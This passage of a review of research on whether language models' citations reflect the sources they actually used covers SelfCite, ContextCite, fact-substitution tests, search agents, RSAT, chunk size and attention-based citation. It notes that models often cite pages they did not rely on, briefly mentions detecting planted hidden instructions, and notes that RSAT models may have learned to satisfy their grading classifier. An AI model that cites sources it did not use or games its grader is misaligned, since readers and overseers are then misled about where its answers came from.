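They then trained the model to produce the better citations directly. For about 2,000 questions, they paired two answers that contained the same statements, one with the model's original citations and the other with the higher-scoring ones, and trained the model to prefer the second. Citation F1 rose to 77.9, but correctness barely moved, from 69.6 to 69.8, as expected when the training does not reward better statements.

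Citations with higher rewards also tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of choosing it better. To counter this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs. Without this correction, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. With the correction, F1 rose to 71.5.

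The reward measures how much the model depends on the text, but GPT-4o checked only whether the cited sentences support the model's statements. The higher F1 therefore shows that the removal test is good at picking out supporting sentences, not how often the trained model's statements depend on the sentences it cites.

SelfCite's reward can also favour citing a page that fits a statement the model made from memory. Such a statement is about as likely with the document as without it, so by the formula above, citing nothing earns a reward of about zero. Citing a page that makes the statement even slightly more likely earns more. In the Berlin example, citing the page would earn a reward of 0.1.

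### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use ablation to trace a statement back to the context without training the model or asking it to cite. Their method makes many copies of the context, each with a random selection of sentences missing, and records how likely the statement is in each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results. Let $v_j$ be 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and let $p$ be the probability of the statement:

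$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

The weight $w_j$ estimates how much sentence $j$ raised the probability. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero because only a few sentences usually matter. In one example, 32 altered copies were enough to analyse a context of 98 sentences.

ContextCite can find sentences that influenced a statement without supporting it. If a model gets a fact wrong because it misread a sentence, a search for supporting text may find nothing, but ContextCite can point to the misread sentence. It can also help expose text planted by an attacker. When hidden instructions in the context changed a model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

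Chuang and colleagues compared the two approaches by citation F1. ContextCite, applied to answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 64.3 with 32 altered copies and 68.9 with 256. Their trained version of LongCite-8B scored 77.9. But F1 isn't a fair test of what ContextCite is designed to do. If it correctly identifies a sentence that the model misread, GPT-4o will mark the citation as wrong because the sentence doesn't support the statement.

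### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Another way to find out where a statement came from is to make the context contradict the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both an answer and the supplied passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

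Across six open models, the share of claims made from memory rather than from the passages ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models cited a source for between 89% and 100% of these claims, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used the passages.

The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a year by two to five years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may also consider the passage, reject its date as wrong, and give the original date without comment, which the test would count as memory. Some models do detect the conflict. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false number, said it was wrong, and gave the true one.

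Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those 220. So a model's ability to answer from memory is weak evidence that it did.

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether other methods could identify which claims came from memory. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. They say these scores are low because, much as in the lighthouse example, the model can still get the number from another passage or from memory after a deletion. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the number itself with and without the passages, averaged about 0.79. But these methods mostly detect whether the model had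 memorized the number, so they do poorly on claims that it had memorized but took from the passages anyway.

Automatic checks for support also did no better than guessing, with an average score of 0.51. This result reflects the checker's weakness more than post-rationalization, because the altered passages no longer contained the number that the model had given from memory, and a careful checker should have noticed the mismatch. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, and then even a perfect check for support can't show which one the model used.

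### Training a model to report what it relied on

Models can learn to report their sources more faithfully if they are trained specifically to do so. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models short questions with a piece of information that pointed to an answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. When a model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked the question four more times. They labelled the information influential if the model repeated the answer at most once, and not influential if it did so three or four times. They then trained the model to end each response with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none".

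They scored these lines by averaging a model's accuracy on information that influenced its answer with its accuracy on information that didn't, so a model that always or never gives credit scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5.5, for example, credited the user's suggestion in 55% of cases where the suggestion had changed its answer, but also in 23% of cases where it hadn't.

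When Zhou and colleagues attached the lines to the wrong examples during training, Qwen3-8B stayed at chance, so the model needed training on lines that matched its own behaviour, not just practice with the format. LongCite's citations don't provide this, because GLM-4 produced them by searching for supporting text, not by testing what the model in training relies on. Still, short answers with a single piece of added information are much easier to test than a long summary, where every statement may depend on several sentences.

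### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not directly train a model to cite faithfully, but it might still improve citations indirectly, for example by making the model read its sources more carefully.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) looked for such an effect in three search agents, which are models trained to run searches and answer from the results. The agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their training rewarded correct final answers, and R-Search's also rewarded steps in its search. Khan and Bhuyan compared each agent with the original model on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Every model received the same five passages per question and couldn't search for more.

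Khan and Bhuyan used a version of Wallat and colleagues' test, copying four words from a cited sentence into a passage that the model hadn't cited. In one case, the original model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

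They also added a control that the earlier experiment lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the copied words, so they subtract the rate at which this happens:

$$A = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words not added})$$

In the main test, the second term is zero. Without the added words, the context is identical to the original, and the model repeats its original answer, in which it didn't cite that passage for the sentence.

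The control matters more when the words are added to a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage, the original model cited it in 58 of 69 cases on one dataset with the added words and in all 69 without them, so the high rate with them is not evidence of severe post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the rate was 9 of 69, or 13%. This is a reason for caution about the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages.

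To measure the effect of training, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the original model's rate from the agent's:

$$\text{difference-in-differences} = A_{\text{agent}} - A_{\text{original}}$$

A negative result means that the agent's citations moved less often. The table gives these differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Dataset | Original model's rate | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
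|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

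Khan and Bhuyan summarise the original model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That rate fits the results on Natural Questions and HAGRID. With QAMPARI included, 145 of 1,123 citations are unfaithful, or about one in eight.

None of the agents clearly improved. R-Search did worse than the original model on all four datasets, but only the RAGTruth result was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant under two alternative versions of the test. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but that is roughly half of the original model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID. On Natural Questions, the interval for Search-R1 includes a fall from 14.0% to 7.1%. A very large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

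The test conditions may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. They had learned to search over several steps, but here they had to answer at once from passages they hadn't chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates come from partly different questions.

As in the earlier experiment, a citation that moves doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan note that citing the passage could count as following instructions, since the prompt told the model to use only the passages and the words they had added gave this one part of the answer. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

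The study also didn't include a model trained on cited answers. It suggests that rewarding correct answers does little to change how a model cites, but it can't show whether citation training would do better.

### Rewarding citations that support the answer

*RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) did add citations to the reward. It trained small models to answer questions about tables step by step, citing the table cells behind each step. The models first learned the format from 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, citations of cells that exist, short citations and "faithfulness".

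Their faithfulness score measures support, not causal use. For a step such as "Team A had 15 wins", software joins the contents of the cited cells into a piece of text. An entailment classifier then estimates the probability that this text supports the step. With $K$ steps $s_k$ and cited contents $e_k$, the score is:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(e_k \text{ supports } s_k)$$

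A step without citations scores zero. The method never deletes or changes a cell to see whether the answer depends on it, so a model could answer from memory, cite a cell that agrees with the answer and still get a perfect score.

To see what this part of the reward contributed, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained two of the models again without it:

| Model | Training | Faithfulness score | Answer F1 |
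|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Full reward | 0.977 | 0.619 |
| Qwen 7B | Without the faithfulness reward | 0.117 | 0.635 |
| Llama 8B | Full reward | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Llama 8B | Without the faithfulness reward | 0.031 | 0.638 |

Answer F1 measures how closely the words of the final answer match the expected ones. It rose slightly in Qwen and fell slightly in Llama, but with 500 test questions, either change could be chance. The faithfulness score fell sharply in both models. The models had scored 0.234 and 0.288 before reinforcement learning, so training without this reward made their citations worse. The remaining rewards may have encouraged the models to cite a few cells, with little regard to which ones.

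This shows that answers can stay about as good while their citations stop supporting them. The quality of the full models' citations is less clear. The same classifier provided the training reward and the final score, so the models may have learned to satisfy that classifier, and no human judges checked the results. The answers became 40% to 55% shorter during training, and in some models they shrank to a single step. A step that just repeats a cell is an easy way to earn a high score, as with the copying that Pham and colleagues observed.

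### When support is enough

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true may not care how the model arrived at it. If the cited page states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the reader can accept the claim even if the model never used the page. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between sources that support a statement and sources that caused the model to make it, and classifies question answering and fact-checking as uses that need only supporting sources.

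This is a good reply to much of the concern about post-rationalization, as long as the reader opens the source and can judge it. The Batman citation would fail that check, because a stray phrase at the end of a cartoon's plot summary is poor evidence about a film. But Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents are often difficult and readers may treat a citation as a sign that the model took its answer from the source. That trust is misplaced if the model answered from memory and then found a page that seemed to agree.

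Knowing where an answer came from also matters for correcting mistakes. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends the wrong dose and cites a guideline. The hospital needs to replace the guideline if the dose came from it, but doing so may change nothing if the dose came from the model's weights. Worledge and colleagues argue that debugging a model requires both kinds of source, because developers need to know what influenced the output and whether it is relevant to the error. Their examples mostly concern training data, but the same reasoning applies to documents in the context.

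A reader may also want to know whether two sources are independent. Suppose a doctor's note suggests a diagnosis and the model gives the same one. The model's answer is some additional evidence if it would have given that diagnosis without the suggestion, but adds none if it gave the diagnosis only because of the suggestion. The reader can tell these cases apart by removing the suggestion and running the model again, but not by checking whether the note supports the diagnosis.

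Claims about how a model uses its context also need causal evidence. LongCite's summaries cite many parts of a report, which shows readers where to find support. To show that the model drew on all those parts, researchers would have to change or remove them and see whether the summary changes.

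## Why might citing help, and what else could explain the gains?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why LongCite's answers scored higher than those of its plain-answer control. They argue that training on citations makes a model better at finding evidence, and that the citation numbers in a half-finished answer help the model keep track of which parts of the document it has covered. A third possibility is that the model learns to claim only what it can cite. Experiments could distinguish these explanations because they predict different results. But the LongCite models also differed from their controls in ways that have little to do with citing, any of which might have raised the scores.

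### What each explanation predicts

If training to cite has made the model better at finding evidence, the improvement is in its weights. It should therefore appear in the first statement of an answer, before the model has cited anything, and remain if software prevents the model from citing. It should also depend on accurate training examples, because a model can't learn to find relevant evidence from examples that cite random sentences.

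In one of LongCite's side experiments, a version of LongCite-9B that cited much less accurately was almost as correct. This suggests that a model can answer well without citing well, but it may be weak evidence against this explanation, because it doesn't show what happens when the training citations are wrong. This version's training citations were probably not much worse. When Zhang and colleagues tested both ways of adding citations to GLM-4's answers, the simpler procedure, which produced this version's training citations, had a citation F1 of 62.8 and CoF had 65.8. They think the model trained on the simpler citations did badly because these point to scattered single sentences, and the resulting strings of unconnected numbers are hard to learn.

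If citation numbers help the model keep track of what it has covered, the benefit arises as it writes, so its first statement should be no better than the control's. The gain should also disappear if software deletes each citation before the model continues. Summaries should benefit most, because they need material from many places. LongCite's largest gains were on government reports, which fits this explanation, but the 8B model also gained 3.4 points on MultiFieldQA, where most questions are about particular facts.

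The citations in the two printed summaries follow the order of the reports, except for one step back. This pattern might well come from a model keeping track of its progress or from one simply following the order of the report.

If a model learns to claim only what it can cite, the main effects should be that it leaves out details it remembers but can't find in the document, and more often declines questions that the document doesn't answer. LongCite's training data does little to encourage this directly. The statements have the same wording in the versions with and without citations, so both models learn to write the same unsupported details. The cited version also contains many statements without citations. On average, a statement has 0.81 citations, and 13% of statements have more than one, so at least 32% have none. Some of these are introductory sentences that don't need a citation.

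### What else differed between LongCite and its control

Zhang and colleagues removed more than the citations when they made the plain-answer training data. The table lists the main differences, with an experiment that would isolate each one:

| Difference | LongCite models | LongSFT controls | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Told to answer from the document and cite it | No instruction | Train on plain answers, with an instruction to use the document |
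| Sentence numbers | In the document | Not in the document | Train on numbered documents with plain answers |
| Statement markers | Around each statement | None | Train on marked statements with every citation left empty |
| Length and layout | Bulleted lists in both printed summaries | Ordinary paragraphs in both | Grade answers of equal length and similar layout |

The instruction, sentence numbers and statement markers could each contribute to the gains. The instruction begins by asking the model to answer "based on the following document", which might be enough to make it follow the text more closely. The numbers divide a long document into labelled units, which might help the model keep similar facts apart. The markers might encourage it to make one clear point at a time.

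The paper doesn't report the first three experiments in the table. In its closest test, it prompted LongSFT-9B to cite by giving it numbered sentences, the instruction to cite and a worked example. The model's answers became less correct. These changes to the input therefore don't seem to help a model that hasn't trained on them, though they might help one that has.

It is harder to tell whether LongCite's answers were generally longer. Length matters because most of the grading instructions reward covering all the points, and a longer answer can cover more of them. The training answers have the same wording in both versions, so nothing obvious in them would teach one model to write more. But LongCite-9B's summary about aid to the Palestinians has about 200 words to the control's 145, and its Homeland Security summary is also longer. In the Duke Energy example, however, the cited answer is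 shorter, at 43 words to 54. The LongCite models write an average of about 5.7 statements per answer, but Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for the controls.

Researchers could test whether the content of the citations matters by shuffling them. They would train a model on the same numbered documents, instruction and marked statements, but attach each citation to the wrong statement. If the gain remained, the format would explain it better than practice at finding evidence. If correctness fell below the control's, the result would be harder to interpret, because wrong citations might teach the model to ignore the document. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test when they trained models to report what they had relied on, and found that the models learned nothing useful from mismatched reports.

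Another test needs no training. Software could insert an empty citation after each statement and let the model continue. The LongCite models' training examples already include empty citations. If the summaries became narrower, the citation numbers must have been helping. If nothing changed, the benefit must come from the training or the altered input.

Zhang and colleagues have released both LongCite models, so other researchers can run this test. They have also released the training data and evaluation code, but they don't list the LongSFT controls among the released models. Anyone who wants to test the controls would have to retrain them, which originally took 18 hours per model on 32 GPUs.

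### Citing afterwards or choosing evidence first

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reverses LongCite's order, as its title suggests, by selecting relevant passages before the model writes. With $r$ for a statement, $e$ for its evidence and $h$ for everything before them, the probability of the two together is then:

$$p(e \mid h)\; p(r \mid h, e)$$

In the harbour example, an evidence-first model would pick out sentences 402 and 403 and then explain why the lighthouse closed. The relevant text would come just before the explanation. But if the model picked the wrong sentences, the mistake could carry over into the answer.

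Zhang and colleagues decided against choosing evidence first because a selection may leave out something important. They tested this with GLM-4, using a search program to find the 40 chunks or sentences closest in meaning to the question. GLM-4 then answered from this selection alone. The last three columns of the table give correctness on three of the test sets:

| What GLM-4 read | Citation F1 | Correctness ratio | GovReport | HotpotQA | DuReader |
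|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, without citing | None | 100% | 65.9 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Whole document, citing sentences while answering | 65.4 | 95% | 59.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| 40 chunks of 128 tokens | 72.5 | 87% | 49.9 | 69.8 | 77.3 |
| 40 sentences | 79.1 | 79% | 29.0 | 53.3 | 76.5 |

As GLM-4 read less of the text, its citations improved but its answers got worse. A short selection makes it easy to find the right sentence to cite, but it may not contain everything the answer needs. Answers worsened most on GovReport, partly because the prompt asks only for a one-page summary of the report, which gives a search program almost nothing to look for. Selecting evidence first did not make answers worse on DuReader, where the questions are ordinary web searches.

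This is a good argument against discarding most of the document, but a model can select evidence itself first and still have the full text available when it answers. For example, Anthropic's sample prompt *Cite your sources* instructs the model to print short, relevant quotations in numbered order, or "No relevant quotes" if it finds none, and only then to answer. The model therefore has a chance to detect that evidence is missing before it makes a claim.

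Anthropic now recommends the citation feature built into its API instead of this prompt. It lists better citations, a guarantee that every citation is valid, and possibly fewer output tokens as advantages, but it does not list more correct answers.

FRONT and LongCrafter train models to quote before they answer. A model that collects quotations first also works through the problem in steps, and these steps might help even without citations.

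### Reasoning steps without citations

Lin, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Long Context Understanding via Supervised Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether such steps help on long financial documents. They collected 6,911 annual reports in English and Chinese and generated 46,457 questions about them, many of which require figures from several reports to answer.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers in three stages. For a question about how a company's revenue had changed, for example, it first listed the figures it needed, such as revenue in 2018, 2020 and 2022. It then searched the reports for each figure and wrote down what it found. Finally, it combined the findings into a conclusion.

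Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the full answers and another on the conclusions alone. Before this, they had extended the model's context window to 262,000 tokens. They tested both copies on the financial questions in Loong, a benchmark of questions about several documents. GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy, hallucination and completeness:

| Length of context (tokens) | Llama-3.1-8B before this training | Trained on conclusions only | Trained on steps and conclusions |
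|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | 60.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| 50,000–100,000 | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.5 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 40.5 | 29.5 | 65.1 |
| 200,000–250,000 | 30.9 | 22.1 | 60.4 |

With short contexts, training on the steps made little difference. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the model trained with the steps scored more than 35 points higher than the model trained on conclusions alone. Even on questions that need only one fact from one document, the model trained with the steps scored 77.9 at the longest contexts, while the other scored 43.4. The training examples had no sentence-level citations, so a model can get much better at using a long context without learning to cite.

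Part of this difference reflects a weak control, as in LongCite. Training on conclusions alone made the model worse than the original in every length range above 50,000 tokens. The full training gained about 25 points overall compared with the original model. The answers with steps were also nearly 200 tokens longer on average, which might raise their scores if the judge rewards completeness. The training and test questions both concern financial reports, although from different companies. On two more general long-text question sets, the gains over the original model were only 5.4 and 2.6 points.

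The steps are also somewhat like citations, because each one names the figure, the company and often the year, which tells a reader roughly where to look. To separate the effect of citations from that of reasoning, researchers need to compare reasoning with and without citations. Yang and colleagues made roughly this comparison in *LongFaith* and found a gain from citations so small that it could be due to chance. Their tests used much shorter contexts, so the gain might be different for a long report.

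Reasoning steps are therefore a serious alternative explanation for LongCrafter's gains, but a poor one for LongCite's, because a LongCite model and its control both start answering immediately.

### How much text a citation should cover

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations as precise as LongCite's have drawbacks. They prompted four models with 8 to 120 billion weights to answer 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite. The models always received the whole document, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited chunks by number.

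A model that cites larger chunks usually cites more text in total, which alone could improve its score. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared statements that cited similar amounts of text. Chunks of four to eight sentences gave the best citation F1 in 12 of these 16 comparisons, and larger chunks did in the other four. When Llama-3.3-70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences for a statement, for example, its F1 was 0.37 with one-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks.

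The method of scoring accounts for some of this advantage. Suppose that only sentence 14 supports a statement, but the model cites sentences 13 to 16. With one-sentence chunks, it has made four citations, of which one is relevant. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1, and F1 is:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

If the same four sentences form a single chunk, the model makes one relevant citation and F1 is 1, although the reader has the same text to check.

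Wang and colleagues acknowledge that precision is more lenient with larger chunks, but reply that recall, which scores all the cited text together, also tended to peak below the largest chunk size. This shows that very large chunks can do harm, but the lenient precision score may still explain some of the improvement from one-sentence to four-sentence chunks.

LongCite avoids much of this problem because it counts a range such as "13–16" as one citation. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, GLM-4 had a citation F1 of 65.4 with such ranges and 51.6 with fixed 128-token chunks. The chunks could begin or end in the middle of a sentence, and the ranges let the model decide how much to cite. GLM-4's correctness ratio was 95% with both methods.

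The size of the chunks made little difference to correctness in Wang and colleagues' study too. The table compares one-sentence chunks with the size that gave each model its best citation F1, with all amounts of cited text combined:

| Model | Best chunk size | Relative gain in citation F1 | Correctness with one-sentence chunks | Correctness with best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 sentences | 27.8% | 0.631 | 0.617 |
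| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 sentences | 58.8% | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 sentences | 25.5% | 0.719 | 0.724 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 sentences | 18.2% | 0.590 | 0.616 |

If better citations generally led to better answers, citation gains of this size should have raised correctness more clearly. Training with SelfCite also improved citations but hardly changed correctness. Wang and colleagues only prompted their models, so chunk size might matter more when a model trains on it. The results also suggest that LongCite's gain is unlikely to come from how finely it numbers the text, although testing the effect of numbering itself would require documents with no numbers.

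Larger chunks aren't necessarily better for readers. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check a citation or how often they reach the right conclusion. But short chunks don't guarantee short citations. With one-sentence chunks, statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences cited about nine separate sentences on average, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of those sentences relevant.

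### Reading citations from attention

*Reading Citations from Attention* describes a method that lets a model answer normally, without writing citations, then works them out from one of its attention heads. Most heads are unsuitable, so the method first tests them on 200 examples from LongCite's training data. For each clause of an answer, it finds the source sentence closest in meaning. It favours the head that most often attends to that sentence, and penalises heads that concentrate on a single sentence when nothing in the source matches the clause.

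Once it has chosen a head, the method adds up the attention that each source sentence receives while the model writes a clause. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share that sentence $j$ receives during clause $i$, and $M$ the number of sentences in the document. The confidence score for a citation is:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{H_i}{\ln M}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

The fraction measures how widely the attention is spread. It is 0 if all the attention is on one sentence and 1 if every sentence gets an equal share. Suppose the head puts 90% of its attention on sentence 14 of the harbour history and spreads the rest evenly over the other 599. The fraction is about 0.15, so the score is 0.75. With perfectly even attention, the score would be almost −1. The method cites a passage only if the score is above −0.7, so it would cite sentence 14 in the first case and nothing in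 the second. It can also cite several sentences for one clause if each gets more than half as much attention as the top one.

The published average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite ranges from 82.7 to 86.4. The highest figure belongs to LongCite-8B, which had citation training, but the three models without it still reached 82.7 to 85.3. These averages count every question equally, while the 72.0 for LongCite-8B's written citations counts every test set equally. The table puts all the scores on the second basis:

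| Model | Citations written by the model | Citations added by matching meaning | Citations read from attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.3 | 65.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 66.7 | 81.4 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | Not reported | 85.6 |

Developers can therefore get good citations without changing how a model answers. The three ordinary models received no instruction to cite, so their answers and correctness scores stay the same. Adding citations afterwards by matching meaning also leaves the answers unchanged, but is less accurate. Reading attention, however, requires access to the model's internal values, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models.

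The results also weaken the case that a model needs citation training to learn to find evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores only 19.7 when it writes its own citations, yet one of its attention heads usually points to a supporting sentence. Much of its difficulty seems to be in reporting the right sentence number.

These scores don't show that a model relied on the sentences it attended to, despite the word "faithful" in the paper's subtitle. The method chooses an attention head for its agreement with sentences of similar meaning, and GPT-4o then judges whether the cited sentences support the answer. The experiments don't test whether deleting those sentences changes the answer. The anonymous paper also provides little information about the method's weaknesses, because its limitations section is about merging fine-tuned models instead.

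LongCite-8B's lead over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6 to 81.4, might mean that citation training sharpens attention to evidence, as the paper suggests. But LongCite-8B was also given numbered sentences and an instruction to cite, had already been trained on the data used to choose its attention head, and wrote different answers. LongSFT-8B would be a better comparison because it was trained on the same documents and answers, without the citations. If both models were given the same input and the same answer to read, their training would be the main difference.
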